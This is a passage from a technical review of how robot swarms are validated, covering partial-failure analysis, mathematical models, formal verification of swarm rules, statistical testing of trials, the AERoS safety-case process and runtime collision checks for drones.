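Other recent work relies on the control program to recover from failures. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), swarms with learned controllers kept foraging, moving in formation and searching for survivors after some robots failed. The paper presents these as representative tests and makes no claim about the worst case. But the worst case is what matters for validation, and in the Bristol work it was a robot that had only partly failed.

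### A weaker premise and a useful precedent

The 2005 argument for swarms included both their redundancy and their simplicity. The anchoring results weaken the claim about redundancy, and the remedies make it harder to keep the robots simple. A fault detector can miss a broken robot or expel a healthy one, so it adds rows to the failure table and must itself be validated. A swarm that needs a detector, a repair procedure and perhaps a leader has lost part of its advantage over a conventional system, whose designers also have to build in fault tolerance.

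Conventional systems have partial failures too. For example, the switches that spread the US telephone outage of January 1990 had not failed completely but were recovering from a fault. However, designers of conventional systems can often isolate a suspect component, whereas in a swarm the interactions that produce the wanted behaviour also let a broken robot hold the others back.

The Bristol group found and analysed the problem without a special theory of emergence, which supports the other side of their case. Winfield and Nembrini identified the anchoring robot with a standard failure table. Trials with different robots and a different rule for staying together then confirmed that partial failure was the serious case, and applying a textbook formula to the measurements gave a prediction that could be tested with 40 robots. The work did require trials of the whole swarm, because testing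 a single e-puck could not have produced the figure of 879 seconds.

The table was less reliable about completely dead robots, which it rated harmless to all five behaviours. That rating was nearly correct in the open arena where Bjerknes and Winfield ran their trials, but not in O'Keeffe's corridors. Engineers who want to use a swarm inside a collapsed building would have to redo the table for that setting.

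## What mathematical models and formal proofs have shown about swarms

The reliability calculations assume that a swarm of healthy robots does its job. To show that it does, engineers have to derive the swarm's behaviour from the rule each robot follows. The methods they have tried range from equations for the average robot to theorems that cover every possible run.

### Equations for averages

Rate equations, which chemists use to follow reacting molecules, are the least demanding method. The modeller sorts the robots by what they are doing and writes down how quickly they pass from one activity to another. Suppose N robots roam a walled arena, and at any moment A of them are avoiding an obstacle while the rest drive forward. If a driving robot meets something with probability p each second, and needs T seconds on average to get clear, then

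dA/dt = p(N − A) − A/T

The first term counts robots that start avoiding and the second counts those that finish. The two balance when A = NpT/(1 + pT). With 60 robots, p = 0.05 and T = 4, about 10 robots are avoiding at any time. If the obstacles are mostly other robots, doubling the swarm also doubles p, and the number avoiding rises from 10 to about 34.

Early models of this type relied on two assumptions that fail for the Bristol wireless swarm. The first was that a robot's next move depends only on what it is doing at that moment. A Bristol robot turns back because it has just lost a neighbour, so its move also depends on a memory of earlier contacts. The second was that the robots fill an arena of known size evenly, which determines p. The Bristol swarm has no walls, and the space it takes up depends on how the robots turn, so the model should also predict the rate of encounters.

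The 2008 modelling paper by Winfield, Liu and colleagues dealt with this by using separate states for robots with different numbers of neighbours. According to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), the modellers estimated the probabilities of moving between states and then validated the model against a simulation. Agreement with a simulation is useful, but the model then omits whatever the simulation omits.

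Rate equations also predict averages, but safety claims are usually about exceptions. An average loss of one robot per mission could mean that every mission loses one robot, or that one mission in 20 loses all 20 of its robots. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano add that these equations require an expert to set up and typically describe the population, not individual robots.

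Some newer models also track where the robots are. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* uses an equation for the density ρ of robots in each phase of a task, such as searching or returning:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(uρ) + ∇·(D∇ρ) + R

The first term describes robots moving at velocity u, the second describes them spreading out from crowded areas, and R describes them switching between phases. Each robot drives at velocity u − (D/ρ)∇ρ, so it heads for its goal while moving away from crowded areas. The robots' motion matches the equation only in the limit of very large numbers of robots, and each robot must rely on an estimate of the density around it.

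### Stating the behaviour in logic

A guarantee about every run needs an exact statement of what the swarm must do. NASA looked for a suitable notation for its proposed Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm, a mission to send swarms of small spacecraft to the asteroid belt. Its researchers compared four formal methods:

- Communicating Sequential Processes describes components by the messages they exchange.
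- The Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems adds weights that can represent how likely an action is.
- X-machines are state machines with a memory.
- Unity Logic is for reasoning about conditions that a program's steps preserve or bring about.

According to Winfield, Sa and colleagues in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2005), the researchers concluded that none of the four was sufficient by itself. They did not go on to verify a particular swarm.

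Winfield and colleagues used temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. They wrote out a simplified alpha rule for one robot, joined N copies with "and", and stated two behaviours that they hoped would follow. The first was that there would always be a later time when every robot has a neighbour. The second was that, from some point on, every robot would have at least k neighbours.

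They pointed out that a swarm could satisfy the second property even after splitting into separate groups of k + 1 robots. Proving the property would therefore not show that the swarm stays together, so someone has to validate the specification as well. In first trials with an automatic prover, they had to restrict the problem to a finite grid and a fixed number of robots, and the proofs took a long time.

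### Every run of two or three robots

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied model checking to the alpha rule in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012). They mostly used two robots on square grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, or three robots on the smaller grids. The edges wrap round, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot heads north, south, east or west, moves one square at a time and detects others in the eight surrounding squares. They set α to 1, so a robot needs only one neighbour to count as connected. They checked whether every robot has a neighbour infinitely often, which would mean that no robot is permanently lost.

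When the robots took turns to move, the property failed even with two robots. When they all moved at once, it held for two robots but failed for three, on every grid tried.

Dixon and colleagues had expected independent timing to be the realistic choice, since the robots share no clock. They chose simultaneous moves instead because the physical robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per movement, so two robots that lose each other react at almost the same moment. The favourable result for two robots depends on this judgement about the hardware.

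The model checker produced this failure for three robots on the 5 by 5 grid, with positions given as column and row:

| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), north | (0,1), north | (1,0), south |
| 1 | (0,1), north | (0,2), north | (1,4), south; contact lost |
| 2 | (0,2), north | (0,3), north | (1,0), north |
| 3 | (0,3), north | (0,4), north | (1,1), north |

Robot 3 turns back, as the rule requires, but robots 1 and 2 are still in contact with each other, so neither turns. All three now drive north at the same speed, with robot 3 two rows behind, and from step 2 their positions repeat every five steps.

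Doubling the radio range did not help. With α at 2, all three robots could end up driving the same way, each without the two neighbours it needed. Dixon and colleagues attributed the failures to the alpha rule's known weakness at single links, and they saw runs of the same form in a separate simulation.

The model checker proved that such runs exist but did not estimate how often they would occur. Physical robots would be unlikely to hold parallel courses at exactly equal speeds for long.

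The swarms were tiny because the number of states grows so fast. A robot on an n by n grid has n² positions, four headings and two modes (driving forward or trying to rejoin). The totals, including a projection for ten robots, are:

| Robots | 5 by 5 grid | 8 by 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 8 million | 134 million |
| 10 | about 10²³ | about 10²⁷ |

When the robots moved simultaneously, checking two of them took less than a second, but checking three could take more than an hour. The Bristol group's simulations of the same rule typically had 40 robots. Dixon and colleagues proved that in some cases they did not need to check larger grids, because a failing run that does not depend on the grid wrapping around at its edges also occurs on every larger grid.

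Because the robots are identical, a model can often count how many are in each state instead of tracking each one, which reduces the number of states. Ten robots with ten states each have ten billion joint states but only 92,378 possible sets of counts. Dixon and colleagues describe earlier work that modelled foraging robots this way but ignored their positions, which are essential for modelling a swarm that has to stay together.

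### Proofs for every size of swarm

Parameterised verification goes further by leaving the number of robots open. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) applied it to the alpha rule on a 5 by 5 grid. The paper looked for a cutoff, a number of robots at which adding more no longer changes whether a property holds.

Their tool took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three for the property that each robot knows it will have contact infinitely often. The property fails with three robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm. When the tool checked one swarm size at a time, it needed 197 seconds for five robots and timed out at seven. The paper gives α as 2, although its counterexample treats two robots within range of each other as connected.

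This proof also shows that failure is possible without showing how likely it is. The robots all start on one square, and any number of them can share a square. In the failing run with three robots, two drive east together while the third sets off west, turns back and never catches up. A swarm of a thousand can fail in the same way if all the extra robots copy one of the pair. But if 20 robots each chose one of four headings at random, the chance that 19 would go one way and the other would go the opposite way is about one in 14 billion. Larger swarms can also fail in other ways, and the proof gives no probability for any of them.

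The search for a cutoff may never end, because the general problem is undecidable. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, another 2015 paper, Kouvaros and Lomuscio looked instead for an emergence threshold, a number t such that a given property holds in every swarm of t or more robots. They call a property emergent if it has such a threshold. The property may fail in smaller swarms, and t need not be the smallest number that works.

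Their procedure always finishes with a correct answer, because they restrict what robots can detect. A robot in their model reacts to which actions its neighbours perform, but not to how many neighbours perform each one. Extra robots that copy existing ones therefore make no difference to the others, so a larger swarm can do anything that a smaller one can. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Build an abstract model.** A property refers to some number of robots, m, and the model follows only m robots exactly. For all the others, it records which states have at least one robot in them. If each robot has three possible states and m is 2, there are nine combinations for the two robots and seven possible sets for the rest. Leaving aside the surroundings, those 63 abstract states represent swarms of every size above two.
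2. **Prune it.** An endless run might need endlessly many robots. The procedure therefore lays out the runs as a tree and cuts each branch once a cycle has repeated a certain number of times. The limit depends on how deeply the property nests operators such as "eventually" and "always". Repetitions beyond it cannot change whether the property holds.
3. **Count the robots.** For each branch, the procedure works out how many robots are enough to carry out every step. If one robot enters a state and robots then leave that state in three different ways at once, two more must already have been there. The procedure adds up these shortfalls along each branch, takes the largest total and adds m.

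The property holds either in every swarm with at least a threshold number of robots or in none of them. An ordinary model checker can then test a single swarm of exactly that size, and if the property holds there, it is emergent.

### The beta rule with 16 or more robots

Kouvaros and Lomuscio analysed a simplified beta rule on a 5 by 5 grid whose opposite edges join, with a radio range of one square. They considered the property that every robot knows it will eventually become and remain connected to every other robot, either directly or through a chain of neighbours. In this logic, a robot "knows" something if it is true in every situation that the robot cannot tell apart from the actual one.

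The count came to 16. The property fails for a swarm of 16, so it fails for every larger swarm and is not emergent. This finite calculation proves the result for infinitely many swarms, which testing could not do.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the robots "will not eventually congregate into a stable cluster", but their result supports only a weaker claim. The property requires every run to reach a point after which no possible continuation could separate any two robots. A swarm can violate it because a separation always remains possible, even if none occurs. Nembrini and Winfield allowed short separations in their tests of the beta rule, so their good simulation results are compatible with this proof.

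The model also differs greatly from a physical swarm. Its robots all move at once, sense perfectly and share squares. A swarm of 1,000 would have to share, since the 25 squares would hold an average of 40 robots each.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also set β to 0. In their version, a robot turns back if fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect a lost robot, so this condition is never met when β is 0. Under the original rule, a robot turns back if β or fewer can, so it would still turn back if none could. Even then, 0 is the weakest setting, and the Bristol simulations used 2 to hold the swarm together.

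Thresholds only partly answer the objection that swarms change abruptly with number and density, because they apply to a fixed grid. A threshold rules out surprises when more robots join the same 25 squares, but not when a swarm spreads over more ground as it grows from 100 robots to 10,000. In the earlier calculation, isolated robots become likely when a swarm grows this way.

### Adding probabilities

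Engineers can get more useful answers if they give each action a probability. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), check whether a swarm achieves a given result within k steps with at least a stated probability. With this deadline, their procedure can always determine whether an emergence threshold exists and, if so, find one.

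The procedure relies on the idea that, at each step, at least one robot in a large enough swarm will almost certainly take each possible action. It first calculates the property's probability assuming this always happens. If that probability is higher than required, it then calculates how many robots are needed to make the assumption likely enough.

Their example is a group of robots that start on one square of a grid whose edges wrap around and have to visit every square. Each robot marks the squares it visits and moves to the neighbouring square with the fewest marks, choosing at random between tied squares.

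On a 3 by 3 grid, every square is within two moves of the start. A robot has four equally good first moves and, if other robots have taken all of those, two equally good second moves, so there are eight equally likely routes. The chance that M robots all miss a particular route is (7/8)ᴹ, so the chance that at least one of the eight goes unused is at most 8 × (7/8)ᴹ. This bound first falls below 1% at 51 robots, which matches the threshold that Lomuscio and Pirovano's tool found for 99% reliability.

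| Grid | Moves allowed | Threshold for 50% | Threshold for 95% | Threshold for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 2 | 20 | 38 | 51 |
| 5 by 5 | 4 | 85 | 145 | 183 |

These thresholds are probably higher than necessary, because two routes lead to each of the farthest squares and one robot there would be enough. On a 10 by 10 grid, the tool took about four seconds to establish that a threshold exists for 25% reliability, but ran out of time before finding it. A designer could still use a figure such as 51 robots, provided that the robots choose independently and none breaks down.

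Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable in general, and Lomuscio and Pirovano offer only a partial procedure in their counter-abstraction paper. The procedure again records which states contain at least one robot. The resulting model includes every run that a real swarm could have, plus some that no swarm could. If even the worst-case probability in this model is good enough, the property holds for swarms of every size. Otherwise, the result doesn't show whether the swarm or the extra runs caused the failure.

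They built this into a tool and tried it on foraging robots, robots moving along a track and the jamming of a radio channel. Lomuscio's group has also extended its non-probabilistic tool to robots that develop faults, which any analysis of the anchoring problem would need to cover.

### A theorem about gathering

*A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (Cannon, Daymude and colleagues, 2016) proves that a local rule makes a group of "particles" gather into a compact cluster. The particles are simple computing elements on the points of a triangular lattice. Each has a small fixed memory and communicates only with its immediate neighbours. It has no identifier, no compass and no count of the other particles.

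The group starts out connected. On its turn, a particle checks whether it can move to an empty point next to it. It stays put if the move could disconnect the group or create a hole, which it can determine from the points around it. Otherwise, it moves if it would have at least as many neighbours afterwards. If it would lose d neighbours, it moves with probability λ⁻ᵈ, where λ is a fixed number above 1. With λ at 4, a particle that would lose two neighbours moves with probability 1/16.

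In the long run, the probability of a shape is proportional to λᵉ, where e is the number of neighbouring pairs. For n connected particles with no holes, e = 3n − p − 3, where p is the perimeter. For example, a hexagon of seven particles has a perimeter of 6 and 12 neighbouring pairs. The probability of a shape is therefore proportional to λ⁻ᵖ, which favours compact shapes.

However, there are far more sprawling shapes than compact ones. The number of shapes with perimeter p grows no faster than roughly (2 + √2)ᵖ. If λ is greater than 2 + √2, or about 3.41, the penalty for a long perimeter outweighs the number of shapes that have one. Cannon and colleagues proved two results:

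- **Compression:** for every λ above 2 + √2, there is a constant c such that the long-run perimeter is at most c times the smallest possible.
- **Expansion:** for every λ between 0 and 2.17, the long-run perimeter is at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible.

The probability that each result fails becomes exponentially small as the number of particles grows. When λ is 2, each particle is biased towards having neighbours, yet the group spreads out. A designer relying on intuition would probably get this wrong, but the theorem gives the settings to avoid. It does not establish what happens for values between 2.17 and 3.41.

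The compression guarantee is weak for small groups. The counting argument guarantees a perimeter within twice the minimum only if λ is above (2 + √2)², or about 11.7. With λ at 4, it guarantees only a perimeter within nearly nine times the minimum. The largest possible perimeter for 100 particles is 198, when they form a straight line. That is only about six times the minimum of 32, so the guarantee at λ = 4 doesn't rule out any arrangement of that group.

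The particles stay connected at every step because the rule forbids any move that could separate them. A large group with a suitable λ is also compact almost all the time, but the particles never stop moving, and in an endless run they will form every possible shape again and again, including the straight line. They therefore never become permanently compact, much as permanent connection failed under the beta rule. The theorem also gives no limit on how long they take to become compact.

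### From the model to the robots

*Programming Active Cohesive Granular Matter with Mechanically Induced Phase Changes* (2020) describes physical robots, called BOBbots, designed to imitate a gathering rule of this kind. Each has loose magnets round its edge that turn to attract any robot nearby, so it is harder for a robot with many neighbours to leave. The robots went from dispersed to compact as the attraction increased, although they are not confined to a lattice and nothing guarantees that their shapes follow the long-run probabilities in the theorem. This is good evidence that the mechanism works outside the model, but the figure of 2 + √2 applies only to the lattice.

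Engineers can include continuous change in a model, but proofs then become much harder. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues studied robots that come to flash in unison in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022). Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets it to 0. Every other robot then multiplies its own clock by a fixed factor and resets it if the result reaches 1. With a factor of 1.3, a clock at 0.6 jumps to 0.78, but a clock at 0.8 would pass 1, so it resets and is now in step with the robot that flashed.

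Schupp and colleagues showed that 280 robots synchronise from exact starting clock values, in an analysis that took under four minutes. When each starting value could lie anywhere in a range as narrow as 1% of a cycle, the analysis still worked for two robots but did not finish for three within the 60-second limit. The three-robot result is the better guide to what the method can guarantee, because a proof from one exact starting point covers little more than a single simulation.

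The proofs about the alpha and beta rules assume that robots always detect one another correctly, and the physical Bristol robots did not. But engineers can check assumptions this specific on the robots. For instance, Dixon and colleagues' favourable result for two robots requires both to react to a lost contact at almost the same moment, and a bench test can measure the delay between their reactions.

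## Testing, runtime checks and safety cases for swarms

A bench test of two robots can support one assumption in a proof, but only a test of the whole swarm can show whether it does its job. In that test, engineers treat the swarm as a single entity. They define a measurable standard of success, run the swarm many times, and set a pass mark that allows for chance.

### Deciding what counts as success

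*Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) sets a pass criterion for a team of identical rovers that must fetch boxes or barrels from a hazardous area. Some rovers will probably get stuck, so more set out than there are items to collect. The test passes if at least m rovers reach the goods by one deadline and at least k return with an item by a later one. If ten rovers set out, m is six and k is five, the test can still pass when four rovers never arrive and one more breaks down on the way back.

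Nobody can script this test beforehand, because the rovers choose their own routes. The prototype test software therefore picks each step during the test, based on what the rovers have done so far, and removes any rover that becomes unavailable. Some programs check individual rovers, while another checks properties of the whole team by following the messages between all parts of the system. These rovers take orders from a command centre, so they are not strictly a swarm, but the same criterion would suit one.

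Other tasks need a criterion for the swarm's shape. In *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a swarm has to settle into a compact, regular pattern. A trial succeeds if two measures of error stop changing within a time limit, with one below 0.2 and the other below 0.3. The thresholds are empirical choices, so someone still has to show that a swarm just inside them is good enough for its users.

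A system can easily satisfy a criterion that only forbids something by doing nothing. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies the "no collision" criterion in *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that repair robot software. The benchmark therefore also checks that the robot still does its legitimate work. A swarm test similarly needs both a safety criterion and a task criterion.

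### How much a series of successes proves

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies a common form of statistical pass mark to software agents. Engineers run a task repeatedly, typically 10 to 50 times, and pass the system if its success rate reaches a threshold. The guide suggests a threshold of 80% for a task that should succeed 90% of the time, and 100% for a safety-critical task.

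These thresholds are lenient when N is small. With ten runs and a threshold of 80%, a swarm with a true success rate of 70% would pass 38% of the time. With a threshold of 100%, a swarm that fails one run in ten would still pass 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains. Suppose a swarm surrounds its beacon in 18 of 20 runs. One standard method is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) applies to sets of ten robot-training trials. Its two ends are:

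(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 20:

- p̂ + z²/2n = 0.9 + 0.096 = 0.996
- z√(0.0045 + 0.0024) = 1.96 × 0.083 = 0.163
- 1 + z²/n = 1.192

The ends of the interval are therefore (0.996 − 0.163)/1.192 = 0.70 and (0.996 + 0.163)/1.192 = 0.97. An observed rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%.

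If every run succeeds, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which gives:

| Runs, all successful | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 380 | 99% |

*Physical AI* (2026) uses a stricter method and gives a slightly lower figure, 83.2% for 20 successes. The reasoning is similar to that used to calculate failure-free hours for conventional systems, but with runs instead of hours.

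The interval assumes that the runs are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robots run continuously. Twenty runs with the same robots on the same floor in one afternoon may provide much less evidence than twenty independent runs, and they provide none about a different floor.

### From simulation to a thousand robots

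Few groups can run 380 trials of a physical swarm. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) calls large numbers of randomised physical runs impractical, and uses simple simulations to choose a few physical experiments. The simulated runs count as evidence only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) argues that moving a swarm from simulation to hardware raises problems that moving a single robot does not. One example is the infrared interference in the Bristol trials, which appeared only when several robots ran together.

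In the best-known large trial, in 2014, researchers at Harvard programmed 1,024 small robots called Kilobots to assemble themselves into shapes. A Kilobot moves using vibrating motors and communicates with others up to 10 centimetres away by bouncing infrared light off the table. It can measure the distance to a neighbour but not the direction.

Every robot in the pack had the same program and a picture of the target shape. The researchers placed four specially programmed robots beside the pack to mark where the shape should start. Robots on the outside of the pack crept round its edge until they reached these four. Each arriving robot calculated its position from its distances to at least three robots already in place, then crept along the growing shape and stopped inside it. The shape filled up in layers as the pack shrank.

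The researchers had proved that their algorithm would complete a large class of shapes, but physical robots got stuck, lost messages and pushed one another out of place. Such events are rare for any one robot but common in a large swarm. If each robot jammed once in 1,000 hours, ten robots running for 12 hours would usually have no jams, but 1,024 robots would have about twelve. One jammed robot can block every robot queued behind it. A robot that has moved without detecting it broadcasts a false position, which later arrivals use to calculate their own.

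To deal with this, the researchers had the robots monitor one another. A jammed or displaced robot has no internal sensor to detect its fault, but its distances from its neighbours change in predictable ways that reveal the problem. The robot can then restart its motors, signal others to go round it, or recalculate its position.

With these additions, the full swarm formed two different shapes without human intervention, taking about 12 hours for each. Eleven trials with fewer robots also succeeded. However, the idealised models had not predicted that traffic jams would build up behind slow robots, or that some robots would accidentally push stationary ones into sharp corners, which then led to more collisions.

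The trial proved that a thousand cheap, unreliable robots can carry out such a task. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed, because two successes in two attempts put the lower limit on the success rate at only 34%. The trial was also an easier case than the Bristol swarm, because every Kilobot stored a picture of the required result.

Smaller details can still make a simulation differ from reality. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), robots learned several group tasks in simulation by imitating demonstrations. The physical robots had a built-in protection layer that prevented collisions, while the simulation treated collisions as acceptable. When the physical robots had to gather, they slowed down, turned away or stopped further apart than in simulation. But they did better than in simulation on a task that required a controlled speed.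 When they had to spread out or stand still, they rarely met, so the layer made little difference. An engineer therefore cannot correct for such an omission by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score.

### A cloakroom at four levels of detail

Running the same task at several levels of realism shows how closely the results agree. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) call this a corroborative approach and try it on robots that manage a public cloakroom.

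Five robots worked in a room 3.7 metres square with three carriers, which are platforms for coats and bags. A robot wandered at random until it found a carrier, lifted it from below, and wandered on until it reached a deposit zone along one wall. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone by the fire exit, and no more than one at a time was allowed to enter an amber margin around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots were allowed to stand still outside the deposit zone, which in a swarm of five means none.

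The four levels were:

- **A simple simulation:** 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each. Robots detected objects perfectly, and carriers vanished once delivered.
- **A detailed simulation:** ten trials with realistic physics and noise, using the same code as the physical robots. Delivered carriers stayed on the floor.
- **A formal model:** a description of the swarm as a whole, covering searching, picking up, dropping off, and avoiding obstacles during each of these. Its probabilities came from the two simulations, and a model checker analysed it.
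- **Physical robots:** five trials, in which external cameras tracked every robot.

All four levels showed the swarm breaking the fire-exit rule. They disagreed about how badly. The average times per 200-second trial were:

| Situation | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

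The simple simulation gave even more optimistic results. The formal model based on it contained 14 states with a robot in the red zone, compared with 46 in the model based on the detailed simulation.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected such differences, because the robots move at random, the simulators implement their control programs differently, and small inaccuracies build up during a trial. They think averaging over many more trials might narrow the gap, but that running enough physical trials to check would cost too much. Chance could explain part of the gap, since there were only five physical trials. But if the simulation left something out, more trials would measure the gap more precisely without narrowing it.

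The agreement about the fire exit is weak evidence for the model, because almost any model of the room would have predicted a violation. Nothing in the robots' program kept them out of the red zone, which took up about 11% of the floor. If five robots wandered evenly over the room, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or for about 91 seconds per trial. A rule that the swarm broke in only one trial in 100 would be a harder test, but five physical trials would then have a 95% chance of showing no violation.

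The levels were also not fully independent. The formal model used numbers from the simulations, so errors in the simulations carried over to it, and only the physical trials could expose an error that the other levels shared.

Most of the remedies were still proposals. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggested putting a Bluetooth beacon by the fire exit, programming the robots to keep away from it, and spreading the robots out more to prevent clusters. In the simple simulation, robots spent more time avoiding things than working, which could leave them dodging one another indefinitely, so the team planned to add random time limits. The designers had already corrected their first simple simulation, which sent robots straight from picking up a carrier to searching for another. They added a separate drop-off step after the verification engineers pointed out the problem.

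### The stages of AERoS

Test results become a safety case only when someone connects them to a claim about safety. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose a process for making this connection for emergent behaviour. They adapted it from University of York guidance on machine learning, replacing learning with emergence as the source of complexity. They point out that existing international standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots but not properties that arise at swarm level.

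AERoS has six stages:

| Stage | What engineers do | Evidence they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identify hazards, and describe the robots, their surroundings and the wanted behaviour | Safety requirements for the whole swarm |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable limits | Results of an expert review and simulations that check the limits |
| 3. Data | Decide which conditions the tests must cover and how to score them | Reasons for these choices, and a log of assumptions |
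| 4. Emergent behaviour | Create the robots' rules and test the resulting behaviour | A log of design decisions, and test results |
| 5. Verification | Check the behaviour against the safety requirements | A log of results from trials, simulations or formal models |
| 6. Deployment | Put the program on the real system and test it in realistic scenarios | A log of expected differences between tests and reality, and results for the complete system |

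At each stage, engineers also fill in a standard outline that links safety claims to the evidence for them. The six completed outlines together form the safety case. If a later stage reveals a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

In the cloakroom example, the swarm must have fewer than one collision at over half a metre per second in a day without faults. Robots must move at less than a quarter of a metre per second within three metres of a guest. Other requirements specify how much worse the swarm may perform when parts fail, including when half the robots have lost the use of half their wheels. This case resembles the partial failure that held back the earlier Bristol swarms.

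The right method depends on the requirement. A faulty wheel is hard to represent in a formal model, so simulated or physical trials suit it better. A probabilistic model works well for estimating how long robots stand still. During the final trials, engineers must be able to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency.

Some of the limits would be very hard to verify. One requires that severe collisions rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. The random variation in a count of N collisions is about √N, so measuring a rate to within 0.1% takes around a million collisions. At the permitted rate of less than one a day, that would take more than 2,700 years. Simulations could run faster, but they would have to reproduce collision rates far more accurately than the cloakroom simulation reproduced time in the red zone. The process also requires enough repetitions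 to represent typical use but does not state how many, so engineers would have to calculate the number from the confidence they need.

Abeywickrama and colleagues left a worked example of the entire AERoS process for later. AERoS is therefore a plan for collecting evidence, and the 2024 cloakroom trials provide only part of the evidence it requires.

O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019), in *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, started with the individual machine instead. In two projects, one on large swarms of simple robots and one on small groups of sea vessels, they verified each machine's design and then used the combined specifications to verify properties of the swarm. This keeps more of the traceability that engineers of conventional systems rely on, provided the individual specifications include every interaction that matters.

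### Intervening during operation

Engineers can also limit a swarm's behaviour without predicting it. A runtime check monitors the swarm during operation and intervenes before the swarm crosses a stated limit.

Phillips, Tran and Bradley built such a check for drones, which they describe in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. Every half second, each drone goes through three steps:

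1. It calculates a box that contains every position and velocity it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its measurements.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
3. It compares its own box with each one it receives. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers.

Engineers call this box a reachable set. Suppose two drones are 50 metres apart and flying straight towards each other at 5 metres per second. If position could be wrong by 1.5 metres and speed by 1.5 metres per second, then after four seconds each drone could be up to 1.5 + 4 × 6.5 = 27.5 metres ahead of its measured starting position. The two ranges overlap by 5 metres, so the drones brake. At their measured speeds, they would still have been 10 metres apart after four seconds. The method deliberately overestimates the range of positions a drone could reach, which causes some false alarms but misses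 fewer real collisions.

To reduce false alarms, each drone recalculates its box with shorter and shorter time steps, which shrinks the box, until it runs out of time. The calculation takes about five milliseconds on a small onboard computer. Broadcasting takes far longer, so the whole check averages about half a second.

Phillips and colleagues made 140 outdoor flights, counting each drone separately in some tests. Six of the tests were swarm flights with eight drones. To imitate a faulty swarm program, a ground station ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The runtime check detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened. It did not depend on why the drones were converging, so it would have worked equally well if their own rules had brought them together.

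By the formula for successful runs, 140 detections out of 140 support a true detection rate above 97%. However, collisions between drones in the same flight are not independent tests, and the manoeuvre was always the same kind.

In outdoor flights, the team also found that only about 60% of messages arrived. Their simulator had not shown this because it assumed a perfect network. Few research groups would have noticed, because only 8% of the papers in the team's survey included an outdoor experiment. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. This assumes that losses are independent, but jamming or a building could block all five.

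The five messages must also arrive in time. If a message takes d seconds to arrive, a four-second warning leaves 4 − d seconds, so drones should send a new box at least every (4 − d)/4 seconds. Phillips and colleagues' formula adds the delay instead of subtracting it, which makes slow networks look safer than they are. With a typical delay of half a second, the correct formula gives 0.9 seconds, so a box every half second is sufficient. But the slowest message in the second round of flights took 2.8 seconds, which would require a box at least every 0.3 seconds.

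The check also had a design error. In the first flights, it sometimes ran for three times its time limit, because it began another round of calculation whenever any time remained. The team corrected this by making the check predict how long the next round would take. Engineers still have to validate a runtime check, even though it is much simpler than the swarm it protects.

Even a perfect collision check does not show that the swarm will do its job. Eight drones that hover until the ground station tells them to continue satisfy the rule against collisions, but they have stopped tracking their target. If there are many false alarms, they might hardly move at all. The check also does not detect a building, a bird or a drone with a dead radio, since none of them broadcasts a box. And it assumes that the aircraft can brake safely, which would not be true of those that have to keep moving to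 stay in the air.

A runtime check can also change the emergent behaviour, as the collision protection did in the imitation-learning trials. The beacon-seeking e-pucks move because lit robots keep slightly further from their neighbours than shaded ones. A check that forced all the robots to keep the same large distance could remove that difference and stop the swarm. Engineers who add a runtime check therefore have to retest the whole swarm with it switched on.

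### Swarms in service and before regulators

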